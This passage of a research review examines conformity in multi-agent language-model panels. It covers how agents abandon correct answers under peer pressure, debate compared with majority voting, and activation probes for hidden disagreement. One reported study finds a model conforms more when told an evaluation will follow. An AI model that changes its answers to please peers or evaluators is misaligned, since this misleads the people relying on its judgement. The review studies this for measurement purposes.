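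*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) tests the social part of conformity more directly by comparing named and unnamed ballots. Four of its six models followed their peers more often when the ballot carried their name. Naming the ballots hardly affected GPT-5.1, but it conformed much more when the prompt said that an evaluation would follow. The social setting affected the answers in these tests, though a model could have learned this pattern from human writing.

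### Stronger models

In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Shehata and Li, 2026), three commercial models had to find an identifier by linking three facts scattered through log entries. The researchers placed this task inside texts from three benchmarks but did not score the benchmarks' own tasks. Every prompt contained a wrong identifier. In the peer condition, the researchers also added a claim that two AI auditors had agreed on it, although no auditors were run.

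| Source of the surrounding text | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 100% → 43% | 97% → 59% | 100% → 100% |
| SWE-bench | 100% → 23% | 100% → 83% | 100% → 100% |
| Multi-Challenge | 98% → 9% | 87% → 59% | 52% → 50% |

In each pair, the first figure is accuracy without auditors and the second is accuracy with two. The wrong identifier appeared in the text in both conditions, so its presence alone can't explain the difference. Most of GPT-5.4's drop from 98% to 9% can't be conformity to a majority, because its accuracy on those texts had already fallen to 25% when the prompt announced a single auditor and claimed no agreement. On the other two sets of texts, one auditor lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by only 3 or 4 points. The models also differed so much that a result for one is a poor guide to the others.

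In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) accounted for chance by repeating each test. They gave six newer models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, ten sentences with a missing word. Each model first filled each blank 100 times, to show which words it would offer without any influence. It then chose among four words 100 times alone, and 100 times after reading that other participants had all picked a word it chose less often.

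With ten scripted participants, that word's share rose by an average of 49 points if the model had already given it in at least 5% of its open answers. The average rise was 30 points for a new word close in meaning to the model's favourite, and zero for a new word with a very different meaning. For words the models already used, the average ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single participant raised the share of such words by 22 points.

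Several words can fit the same blank, so these shifts aren't errors, and ten sentences are a narrow test. Still, the pattern agrees with Zhu and colleagues' findings on confidence. A wrong majority is probably most dangerous when the agent would sometimes have given the majority's answer on its own.

### Public compliance and private acceptance

Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, where a person outwardly goes along with a group, from private acceptance, where the person comes to agree. A researcher can try to tell which occurred by asking the person again in private. This doesn't work with a language model, because it retains nothing from the discussion unless the text is in the prompt. A new conversation without the peers only repeats round 0.

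Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked for agents' private answers in the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Reading the answer directly had failed in a check where a coordinator told agents which letter to report. In 1,000 cases, the method never ranked the agent's own letter first.

Ni and Zou turned to questions that take two steps to answer. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located, a model first has to identify Spain, but nobody writes "Spain" in the discussion. They call this unstated intermediate fact the bridge. The agent first answers Madrid on its own, then sees three scripted peers all say Rome. If it then switches to Rome, they check whether Spain is still present in its activations at the point where the answer begins.

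They read it with a technique called the Jacobian lens, which turns the state of an intermediate layer into scores for every word fragment, or token, that the model could produce:

$$\text{scores}=W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell),\qquad J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Here h_ℓ is the state at layer ℓ and h_L the state at the last layer. J_ℓ describes how, on average, small changes at layer ℓ affect the last layer, "norm" rescales the result, and W_U converts it into token scores. The researchers checked whether the bridge was among the top 100 of more than 128,000 tokens. They subtracted the same measure for an unrelated bridge and averaged over layers chosen in advance. A score near zero means Spain was no more readable than an unrelated country.

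| Model | Gave in to three peers | Bridge score of those that gave in | Gave in with own first answer hidden | Bridge score of those that gave in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

When agents could see their own first answer, those from three of the four models clearly still represented the original bridge while stating their peers' answer. They might have recovered Spain from the word "Madrid" in their earlier reply, so Ni and Zou repeated the test with that reply hidden. The bridge was then readable in all four models, which means the question alone was enough to produce it.

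Hiding the reply also raised the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in, from 8% to 89%. Part of this increase may be imitation, since with the reply hidden, the peers' identical sentences were the only completed answers to that question in the transcript. Whether a panel's software shows agents their own earlier answers can greatly affect conformity, but few reports mention it. Reports should state this alongside any conformity rate they publish.

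Some evidence also suggests that the retained bridge could still affect the answer. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the original bridge, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of tests with Qwen3.5-4B, compared with 8% for an unrelated bridge. The figures for Qwen3.6-27B were 19% and 9%. The push had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. These tests were exploratory, and the researchers chose the push strength that worked best after seeing the results.

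A readable bridge doesn't prove that the agent privately disagrees. Agents that gave in represented that bridge and, to some extent, the bridge behind the peers' answer too. A low score doesn't prove that the peers persuaded the agent, either. When a coordinator ordered agents to state the peers' answer whatever they believed, the score was 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and at most 0.04 for the others, although nobody had tried to persuade them.

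Ni and Zou report several other limits:

- The size of the effect depends on the cut-off. With the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, the score falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other three, with the first answer visible.
- The test works only on facts the model knows, which were 3% to 9% of the main collection, and the rule for choosing layers differed between models.
- A planned extension to bridges that are people failed its preliminary checks.
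- In unscripted debates, only Llama produced enough cases to analyse. Its 29 agents that gave in had a score of 0.20.

They also took a majority vote on the answers they read from the activations. After one round of unscripted debate, this vote was right 69% to 79% of the time, depending on the model, while a vote on the stated answers was right 71% to 81% of the time. Reading activations may help detect false agreement, but so far it isn't a dependable way to recover an outvoted right answer.

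### Which design supports which claim

| Claim | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|
| Seeing peers affects how often agents change their answers | A re-ask without peers, with the same wording and the same first answer |
| A certain share of agents conformed | Repeated no-peer runs, counting only switches to a peer's answer |
| Agents follow numbers | Peer answers without reasoning, with the number of supporters varied |
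| Good arguments persuade agents | The same answer with sound, faulty and empty explanations of similar length |
| Agents respond to peers as speakers | The same text with no speaker |
| An agent complied without accepting the answer | Evidence from its activations, plus a test of whether that evidence can change the answer; a negative result settles nothing |
| Discussion improves the panel | The vote after discussion against the vote after a no-peer re-ask, on all questions and with costs reported |
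| A working panel loses right minorities at a certain rate | Natural discussion among the panel's own agents |

Most people who run a panel need only the first comparison and the last two. Re-asking only the questions on which the agents disagree adds fairly few tokens. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, it raised the average from 3,500 tokens per question to 4,469, while full discussion raised it to 7,019. If discussion is no more accurate than the re-ask, the additional tokens it uses don't improve accuracy.

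## What happens to correct minorities in open discussion

Records of real discussions can show how often a working panel loses a right answer, which scripted peers can't. In October 2026, Pitre and colleagues published an analysis of 7,300 runs. The questions covered finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge and programming, and two of the tests, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, required facts from several documents. The agents were open models ranging in size from Llama-3.2-3B to gpt-oss-120b.

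In most runs, the agents followed the usual pattern of answering separately and then discussing, with at most five rounds in total. The agents also rated their confidence from 0 to 100 and saw each other's ratings. If they still disagreed at the end, a moderator model chose the final answer.

About 5,800 of the runs were not programming tasks. In these runs, the panel kept a correct initial majority 35.0% of the time and abandoned one 3.6% of the time. It corrected a wrong initial majority in 20.7% of them and failed to do so in 40.6%. Accuracy therefore rose 17.1 points, from 38.7% for the initial majority to 55.8% for the final answer.

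However, correct minorities usually lost. In 5.8% of runs, the panel started with a wrong majority and a correct minority and ended with the right answer. In 13.5%, it overrode a correct minority and ended with the wrong answer. The minority prevailed in 30% of these cases. This figure is close to a minority recovery rate, but it includes some runs that did not start with a wrong majority.

The next table applies the same calculations to each test.

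| Test | Initial majority right | Final answer right | Wrong majorities repaired | Right majorities broken | Right minorities that prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA (finance) | 36.8% | 47.7% | 20% | 5% | 27% |
| HotpotQA | 41.3% | 61.3% | 42% | 12% | 45% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.3% | 66.0% | 29% | 3% | 43% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 7.2% | 63.0% | 61% | 5% | 18% |
| MuSiQue | 21.1% | 35.6% | 21% | 8% | 30% |
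| Ethics | 70.5% | 61.5% | 11% | 17% | 6% |
| All | 38.7% | 55.8% | 34% | 9% | 30% |

The overall gain probably overstates what the agents learned from each other. Missing answers were common, and an agent that returned nothing at first may simply have answered on its next attempt. There was also no control in which agents tried again without input from peers.

### An implausible medical result

MedQA contributes much of the gain, but its figures are hard to believe. Pitre and colleagues found that the initial majority was right in only 7.2% of runs, while the same panels' final answers were right in 63.0%. Medical exam questions usually have four or five options, so even blind guessing would be right 20% to 25% of the time.

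Access to evidence made no visible difference on MedQA, although *When AI Ensembles Outvote the Right Answer* describes the discussions there as more evidence-based. Panels that received only the question scored 62% to 65%, and panels with textbook search and assigned roles scored 64%. Missing answers can't explain the jump either. About half of the MedQA debates had no missing answers, and an agent that failed to answer in one round gave a definite answer in the next only 10.7% of the time.

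The most likely explanation is that the software recorded many correct first answers as wrong, perhaps because it expected a letter and the agent wrote out the option. The MedQA records also contain almost no correct minorities, only about 17 in some 800 runs. If the first answers were misread, most of these "recoveries" never happened, and the same error would also inflate any count of correct answers that no agent gave at the start.

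Without MedQA, the initial majority was right in about 44% of runs and the final answer was right in 55%. The share of wrong majorities repaired falls from 34% to 27%. The 30% figure for right minorities stays the same because so few of those cases came from MedQA.

### Ethics, where discussion did harm

On the ethics questions, discussion lowered accuracy by 9 points. The agents chose between two labels for a described situation, and the initial majority was right 70.5% of the time. Discussion turned 17% of those right majorities wrong and corrected only 11% of the wrong ones. At these rates, discussion would raise accuracy only if the initial majority were wrong on more than 61% of questions.

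Correct minorities did worst on this test, prevailing in 6% of cases. This may be because the agents had nothing to check, since a moral question, unlike an arithmetic one, always leaves room for another consideration. Pitre and colleagues also found that correct answers came with shorter explanations than wrong ones. They cite Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, who reported in 2025 that debate can lower accuracy when agents abandon correct answers after reading their peers' responses.

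### Discussion compared with a vote

Kwak found much smaller effects. In the main tests, three copies of a model with different instructions on how to reason discussed questions without a leader. They corrected 7.5% of the wrong initial majorities and overturned 2.1% of the right ones, which raised accuracy by about 0.7 points. Kwak also ran debates in the style of Du and colleagues on 12 combinations of model and task. These debates changed the vote's accuracy by between −1.4 and +3.0 points.

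Pitre and colleagues' panels may have had more to gain from discussion because many combined a very weak model with stronger ones. A strong agent that is outvoted at first can then persuade the weak ones. A panel of copies of one model has no stronger member to learn from.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) found that discussion did worse than the vote it was supposed to improve. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests, then debated for two, three or five rounds. The table gives average accuracy.

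| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | Vote after 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

Comparing the debate only with a single agent would credit discussion with gains that came from voting. For Llama, the two-round debate is 7.3 points better than one agent but 3.1 points worse than a vote.

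Qwen's average depends heavily on arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six tests, the two methods averaged almost exactly the same. For Llama, a gap of about 2.5 points remains without arithmetic.

Wu and colleagues also found little benefit from plain debate. Three copies of Qwen3-8B averaged 65.2% on four maths tests when they voted and 65.3% when they debated. On four question-answering tests, they averaged 68.2% with voting and 65.5% with debate. Debate used seven to eight times as many tokens as voting.

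### Three discussions about everyday morals

Kwak's records show how individual discussions went. The questions asked whether a behaviour was acceptable (A), dependent on context (B) or unacceptable (C), and the expected answer was C in all three examples. The agents were copies of Llama 4 Scout under the "situational" rule, which reopens a discussion when the agents disagree or when they agree but give conflicting reasons.

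| Behaviour | First answers | After another round | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragging a partner to a film they don't want to see | C, A, A | C, B, C | C |
| Talking back to one's parents | A, B, C | B, B, B | B |
| Feeding pets leftovers against a vet's advice | C, C, C | B, B, B | B |

On the first question, the only agent with the right answer kept it, and one other agent switched to it. On the second, all three agents settled on the middle option, which was wrong. Kwak counts this as a failed recovery from a wrong majority, but the panel started with a three-way tie. On the third, the agents had agreed on the right answer, but the rule reopened the discussion because their explanations differed and contained words such as "however".

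Over 300 runs, the situational rule corrected 49 of 172 wrong majorities (28%) and overturned 23 of 128 right ones (18%), a net gain of 8.7 points. Plain discussion corrected only 4% of the same wrong majorities. This was the only one of Kwak's 12 combinations of model and task where a leadership rule significantly beat plain discussion.

The choice of questions may have helped, because Kwak left out every question whose expected answer was "acceptable", so an agent that moved away from A could never lose a right answer. This may also explain why reopening discussions at random helped. In a separate run, random reopening scored 47.7%, against 43.0% for plain discussion and 51.7% for the situational rule, so about half of the gain did not depend on choosing the right moment.

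The timing still mattered, and the reaction to two-to-one splits mattered most. When Kwak changed the rule so that it no longer reopened those splits, the rule repaired only 7% of wrong majorities. A lone dissenter is therefore a useful sign that a question deserves another look, even though the dissenter is often wrong.

### Why discussion may change little on average

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight, and its chance of choosing an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself.

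Suppose five agents each start with a weight of 6 for the right answer, C, and 4 for the wrong answer, A. Each has a 60% chance of answering C, so on average three of the five do. Adding these answers to the weights gives (6 + 3)/(10 + 5), which is again 60%. In general, if p is the current chance of a right answer, S the total weight and n the number of answers each agent reads, then

$$\mathbb{E}[p_{\text{next}}]=\frac{Sp+np}{S+n}=p$$

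A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. Individual discussions can still go well or badly. The chance falls to 7/15, or 47%, if only one of the five agents answers C, and rises to 10/15, or 67%, if four do. These changes cancel out across many discussions.

The result applies to the average agent, but a panel's answer is decided by vote, and discussion can make the vote less accurate. With the weights above, a vote on the first answers is right 68.3% of the time, and a vote after one round is right 67.5% of the time. If the agents start with weaker convictions, such as weights of 0.6 and 0.4, accuracy after one round drops to 64.6%. All five agents have read the same answers, so an unlucky majority for A misleads all of them at once.

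In the model, agents count answers and ignore the reasons behind them, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. In the version shown here, all agents also start with the same weights and read everyone's answers.

These assumptions fit Kwak's main tests fairly well, since plain discussion barely changed accuracy there. They can also account for an asymmetry in the debates run by Wu and colleagues, where agents in a wrong minority joined a right majority 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the test, while agents in a right minority joined a wrong majority 23% to 51% of the time. The counting model produces a similar gap. With three agents and starting weights of 6 and 4, a lone wrong agent has an 8/13 (62%) chance of next giving the right answer, C, while a lone right agent has a 6/13 (46%) chance of next giving the wrong answer, A. The asymmetry therefore need not reflect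 good judgement, because agents can resist a wrong majority just by having leaned towards the right answer from the start.

The model does not fit the arithmetic results. Qwen2.5-7B was right 81.4% of the time as a single agent, but its panel scored only 67% after three rounds. If discussion left the average agent's accuracy unchanged, the panel would be unlikely to score so far below a single agent. Something in the exchange misled the agents, or perhaps disrupted the format of their answers.

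### Shared mistakes

Estornell and Liu focus more on mistakes that agents share. They define a misconception as a wrong idea that a model rates as a better explanation than the right one for more than half of the questions the right idea would generate. They prove that the average correctness of the final answers falls as more agents share the same misconception. They also prove that in a panel of identical agents, the chance that a round changes the favoured idea approaches zero as the panel grows.

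In Kwak's data, this rigidity does not grow with panel size among small panels. On a test of choosing the more likely of two explanations, three copies of a model in plain discussion ended on the initial majority's answer in 96% to 98% of runs, depending on the model. Five copies did so in 92% to 95%. The theorem concerns very large panels, so these results don't refute it.

The result about shared misconceptions is harder to test because a panel can also fail to recover the "correct" answer when the answer key is debatable. Kwak tried 99 contested stories from a forum where readers judge who was at fault. Plain discussion corrected only 2% to 3% of the wrong majorities for the two models with published rates. But on average only 55% of the human voters had chosen the verdict that counted as correct, so the agents may have been unable to infer it from the story, and their low recovery is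 weak evidence that they share a mistake.

### Larger panels and longer discussions

Larger panels were worse at preserving correct minorities in the study by Pitre and colleagues. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all debates.

| Agents | Wrong majority repaired | Right minority prevailed | Right minority suppressed | Share of these minorities that prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
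| 3 | 19.5% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 41% |
| 5 | 22.2% | 4.1% | 14.7% | 22% |
| 7 | 22.1% | 2.5% | 17.7% | 12% |

The two kinds of minority case together made up 19% to 20% of debates at every panel size, but how often the minority prevailed changed with size. The greater suppression in larger panels is therefore not simply due to their higher chance of containing a right agent.

The three panel sizes were not run on the same mix of tests, and the larger panels included additional models. But when Pitre and colleagues compared panels of three and seven on the same questions, suppression was still higher in the panels of seven. The larger panels made fewer reasoning errors but more often failed to recover after an agent had given no answer.

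With copies of a single model, group size made little difference to accuracy. When Kwak increased the number of agents from three to five, the accuracy of plain discussion changed by between −2.3 and +1.0 points across three models and two tests.

Long discussions often end in wrong answers, mainly because hard questions take longer to settle. In Pitre and colleagues' runs, panels that agreed at once were right 82% of the time, while panels that needed more rounds were right 46% of the time. This comparison can't show whether the extra rounds helped or hurt. Choi and colleagues varied the number of rounds on the same questions, and average accuracy fell as the debates got longer. Kwak raised the limit from three or four rounds to six and found changes of at most 2 points, probably because most discussions had already ended by then.

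More rounds also made the agents' confidence ratings less useful. In debates that ended with the right answer, average confidence rose by 5.5 points from the first round to the last, reaching 93 out of 100. In debates that ended with a wrong answer, it rose by 10.5 points and reached 89. A moderator that relies on the agents' confidence would therefore struggle to tell a correct minority from a wrong majority.

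### When discussion helps

Kwak's clearest gains came from hard competition problems with numerical answers.

| Model | Vote on first answers | After plain discussion | Wrong majorities repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 96.0% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60.4% | 73.6% | 41% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.4% | 94.4% | 76% |

A gain of 13 or 16 points would be hard to explain if agents only counted answers. Kwak suggests that examining a wrong numerical answer tends to reveal the error. An agent can substitute a proposed solution into an equation and see that it fails, whatever the other agents believe.

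Some of the improvement may have come from answering a second time, since Kwak did not run a control in which models tried again without seeing their peers' answers. Llama and Gemma could write only 1,024 tokens per answer, which may have cut off long solutions in the first round. The test had only 50 problems, each run five times, so the results may not hold for other kinds of mathematics. Qwen did poorly in arithmetic debates, so debate doesn't always help even when answers are numerical.

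Evidence helps too. Pitre and colleagues compared panels with and without retrieved documents on the same HotpotQA and MuSiQue questions. Retrieval cut the share of wrong final answers from 74.6% to 36.4%. Much of this gain probably came from better first answers, so it doesn't show that the discussions improved.

A different set of runs better indicates that agents can pass evidence on. In these runs, some agents had special roles, such as an "evidence reader" that could see the supporting text. Agents without access were prompted to rely on their role and the discussion.

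| Test | No agent had the text | Panels with roles | Panels with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 32–39% | 67–76% | 74–78% |
| MuSiQue | 12–18% | 28–51% | 48–53% |

On HotpotQA, the panels with roles did almost as well as those with retrieval, which suggests that informed agents could convince the others or at least the moderator. This may also be why correct minorities prevailed more often on HotpotQA than on any other test. But the paper does not report how many agents in each panel had the text, or give separate results for correct minorities in these runs.

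Panels of different models often score higher than copies of one model, but that doesn't mean they discuss better. Wu and colleagues replaced three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with one each of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The accuracy of plain debate rose from 53.3% to 86.7% on 30 competition problems and from 74% to 82% on graduate-level science questions. The gain may have come from better discussion, or the new members may simply have been better at these problems. Separating the two explanations would require each model's own score and a vote on the mixed panel's first answers. Pitre and colleagues' results can't separate them either, because their same-model and mixed panels answered different questions.

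### Controlling who reads whom

In DEAR, Wu and colleagues' method, a trained controller decides who reads whom. After each round, software converts every agent's reasoning and conclusion into vectors and measures how similar they are. The controller uses these similarities to make its choices, and a second controller uses them to adjust how random each agent's output is. Both controllers learn from whether the panel's final answer was right, while the language models themselves don't change.

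The next table compares the method with a vote and with plain debate, using three copies of Qwen3-8B.

| Test | Vote | Plain debate | DEAR | Right minority agents that joined a wrong majority: plain debate | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.0% | 93.5% | 94.0% | 43.3% | 12.5% |
| MATH-500 | 74.0% | 76.3% | 85.0% | 51.4% | 18.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 91.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
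| TruthfulQA | 74.0% | 68.8% | 80.8% | 41.7% | 18.3% |

With DEAR, agents in a wrong minority also joined the correct majority more often, 83% to 95% of the time, so the method did more than make agents keep their original answers.

However, the other two agents outvote a lone correct agent even if it keeps its answer. So if the vote and the debate started from similar first answers, plain debate's loss on TruthfulQA must have come mainly from agents that abandoned correct majorities.

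This also explains why a panel can have a high rate of harmful conformity and still score well. On MATH-500, DMAD, a method that gives agents different ways to approach a problem, lost 70.8% of its correct minority agents to harmful conformity but scored 78.8%. CortexDebate, which selects peers by their confidence, lost only 23.3% but scored 69.3%. Wu and colleagues don't publish the number of cases behind these rates, which may be small on the easier tests.

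One published discussion shows a full minority recovery. The agents had to work out how many loops a diagram had from its particle physics formula, which contained the factor 1/(4π)⁶. One agent correctly answered three, and the other two answered six because they mistook the exponent for the number of loops. DEAR hid the two wrong answers from the correct agent but let the other two read its solution. One of them rechecked the formula, found that each loop contributes 1/(4π)², and changed its answer to three. In the next round, the last agent read this correction and changed its answer too.

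The first agent's original argument relied on a different part of the formula and was not very strong, but its answer helped by prompting another agent to check the calculation. Wu and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so it shows that such a recovery can happen, but not how often.

### What carries over to newer models

Most of these rates come from small or older models, and even the newest models Wu and colleagues tested are weaker than the strongest models of December 2026. They measured conformity only with Qwen3-8B. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4, they reported only accuracy and token use, which can't show what happened to correct minorities.

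Stronger models will probably produce fewer wrong majorities on any given test. On Kwak's hard maths problems, the initial majority was wrong in about 40% of runs with Llama 4 Scout but only 6% with gpt-oss-120b. What happens to the remaining correct minorities is less clear, because a more capable agent may be better at recognising a sound argument but may also write more convincing explanations for wrong answers.

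Gemma 4 31B repaired 76% of its wrong majorities on the maths problems, but only 2% on the questions about social norms. A repair rate measured on one kind of question therefore poorly predicts the rate on another, even for the same model. Anyone running a panel of current models needs to count its correct minorities on the questions the panel will be used to answer.

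## Correct answers that no model gave at the start

Voting cannot select an answer that no agent gave, but a panel that begins with only wrong answers can still end with the right one after further rounds. This does not prove that the agents worked it out together. In an example from *MAD-Fact* (2025), which describes a panel for checking facts in long texts, three agents named Public, Scientist and News Author all began with a wrong answer. Public switched to the right answer in the second round, and the group eventually agreed on it.

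In this recovery, one agent found the right answer, and then the answer spread. The spread is an ordinary minority recovery, so only the first agent's discovery needs a new explanation, and the other agents may have had no part in that discovery.

| What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|
| An agent switched to an unused option and was lucky | Compare with the chance level described earlier, or ask the question without options |
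| A second attempt would have succeeded anyway | Ask again without showing any other agent's work |
| A first answer was right, but the software missed it | Score the first answers by a second method and read the recovered cases |
| A tool supplied new evidence | Give the control the same tools and log what each run retrieved |
| Someone combined useful parts of several wrong answers | Remove single messages and see whether the recovery disappears |

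"Emergent" also has a stricter meaning elsewhere. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether agents' states predict a group's next state better together than separately, and compared the results with shuffled data. His agents guessed numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. Different prompts produced different degrees of coordination, but the groups' success rates did not differ significantly, so emergence in this sense does not guarantee more correct answers.

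### A second attempt

Questions that every agent got wrong once are not questions that agents always get wrong. If p is the chance that an agent answers a given question correctly, and n agents have all failed independently, the chance that one more attempt succeeds is

$$P(\text{right next}\mid \text{all } n \text{ wrong})=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)^n\,]}{\mathbb{E}[(1-p)^n]}$$

where the averages run over all questions. Take the earlier test in which agents are right on 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones, with a quarter of the questions hard. Three agents all fail on 18.3% of the questions. One new attempt is right on 10.3% of those, and if all three agents try again, at least one is right on about 27%. A panel that always recognised a right answer once somebody gave it would therefore have an emergent recovery rate of 27%, without anybody combining anything.

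Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, measured this effect for a model that reads other solutions. He had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, produce many solutions to each of 60 problems from two mathematics competitions. He then built 472 sets of four solutions, 220 of which contained no right answer. The same model then answered each problem twice, once after reading the four solutions and once from the problem alone.

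| Right solutions among the four | After reading them | Fresh solve | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

After reading four wrong solutions, the model answered correctly 15.5% of the time (top row). It did better without reading any (second column), so the 15.5% is not evidence of synthesis. Reading seemed to help when the set included one right solution, though the difference was not statistically significant.

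Part of the harm in the top row may come from copying. On one of the two competitions, 84.5% of the aggregator's wrong answers matched one of the four answers it had read, while only 37.1% of wrong fresh solves matched one by coincidence. But reading solutions to unrelated problems, similar in length, lowered accuracy by 16 points too. The model also wrote far less when it had solutions to read, averaging about 1,700 tokens against 8,300 for a fresh solve, so it may have done less work of its own.

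The result is narrow. The two conditions in the top row differed on only about 20 problems, and the adjusted p-value of 0.0236 was just below its threshold of 0.025. Each solution also stopped at its first answer. A larger model reading complete solutions might do better.

Training might also help. *Learning to Refine* (2025) reports that a model trained to improve on four candidate solutions was right 5.9% of the time when all four were wrong. Every baseline failed on these problems, but the baselines chose among the four answers, so they could not have scored above zero. The comparison also doesn't show whether the model would have solved the same problems without the candidates. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) describes a similar aggregator, meant to learn both to select a correct solution and to build a new one. Its training rewards a correct final answer either way, so a higher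 score doesn't show which of the two it learned.

The corresponding control for discussions is to ask each model again without showing it its peers' answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) tested this with teams of identical models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Debate was no more accurate than solitary revision in any configuration, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. V-BReE's 132 emergent recoveries were measured without this control, so we can't tell how many of them the panel caused.

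### First answers that only looked wrong

Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model to read several sampled answers and give a final one. According to Farmanfarmaian, the paper's error analysis looked at cases where the model seemed to give a right answer when none of the samples was right. It found that in most of them a sample did contain the right answer, but the software had failed to extract it because of formatting.

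In his data, the number of "all wrong" sets depends on the scoring rule. He scored each solution by the first answer it gave, although nearly all of them continued past that point. When the solutions are scored by their last answer, only 178 of the 220 "all wrong" sets are still all wrong. In the other 42, or 19%, at least one of the four solutions had gone on to reach the right answer. Reading the solutions still lowered accuracy on the 178 sets by about 10 points, so his main finding holds. A correction of that size might overturn the findings of a study that reported only a small number of emergent recoveries.

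Missing answers cause the same problem. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) therefore compares debate with solitary reflection only on questions where every agent gave a readable answer in both the first and last rounds, under both conditions. This excludes some questions, but it avoids counting an answer as recovered when the first-round answer was only missing or unreadable.

The prompt can also cause wrong first answers. *Wrong but Useful* (Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used 240 problems that Gemma 4 31B had solved on its own. When agents had to state an answer before explaining it, 52.0% of their answers were wrong, compared with 32.5% when they could reason first. An agent that answers too early and corrects itself a round later has recovered from the prompt's format, possibly without help from its peers.

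Tools raise a different problem, because the first answer really was wrong and the model then received new information. Farmanfarmaian points to a method that writes tests for its own code and runs them between attempts, so its gains include any that came from the test results. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) presents selected cases in which a model built a right answer out of several failed attempts at a long task. If such attempts include searches, one that ended in a wrong answer may still contain the decisive search result. The recovery is useful to a user either way, but a claim about combined reasoning requires a control that has the same tools and starts with none of the earlier attempts.

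### Wrong answers with useful steps

A model can combine parts of different wrong solutions into a correct answer when the parts are easy to see. Farmanfarmaian constructed problems whose answer was the sum of two numbers and put each number in a different wrong solution. The model was right 76.7% of the time after reading the solutions, and never when it saw only their final answers or only the problem.

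He also describes a natural case with the same small model. The problem asks for the sum of all divisors of 9! that end in 1, which is 1 + 21 + 81 = 103. A method published by Venkatraman and colleagues in 2025, which merges groups of solutions over many rounds, combined correct steps from several flawed attempts into a solution that none of them contained. This is a single chosen example, so it can't show how often this occurs.

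Yang and colleagues looked for a rate. In their system five agents with different roles each send a message, and an integrator reads all five and answers. For a pool of messages P, they define the value of message i as

$$\tau_i=\mathbb{E}[Y(P)]-\mathbb{E}[Y(P\setminus\{m_i\})]$$

where Y is 1 if the integrator's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The value is positive if the integrator does better with the message than without it. They repeated each comparison, because the integrator's answers vary between identical runs.

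In one materials-science problem about rolling metal, all five messages gave a wrong answer. One of them contained a formula that works out to the correct 7.00 mm, but the agent that wrote it answered 1.73 mm.

| What the integrator read | Right answers |
|---|---|
| All five messages | 13 of 40 |
| All except the one with the formula | 0 of 20 |
| All except one other wrong message | 19 of 20 |

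The integrator always failed without the formula, but most of the time another wrong message kept it from using the formula. The example also shows how little combining can differ from repairing, because a single agent had already written nearly everything the answer required.

Across 1,000 problems, 73 wrong messages from Gemma looked helpful at first. Yang and colleagues tested each in 20 new runs, and 34 passed. They estimate that chance would account for at most 11 to 21 of these on average, depending on the method. Replacing helpful messages with neutral text of the same length lowered accuracy by 20 points, so prompt length doesn't explain the benefit either.

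But the finding is fragile. Without one of the five tests, 19 messages passed, fewer than the 22.7 expected by chance under the most cautious estimate. With gpt-oss-120b, only 3 of 23 passed. Wrong messages did harm as well as good, and none of the selection methods tested could reliably identify the helpful ones in advance. Overall, the five-message system scored 0.3 points below a single Gemma solver (interval −2.1 to +1.6).

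### The aggregation paradox

Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026) report in *Beyond Consensus* that a model which reads every agent's complete reasoning can fix wrong answers that all the agents agreed on, and that it fixes more answers than it makes wrong. They call this the aggregation paradox. In their view, many systems lose the chance to make such corrections because they stop as soon as the agents agree.

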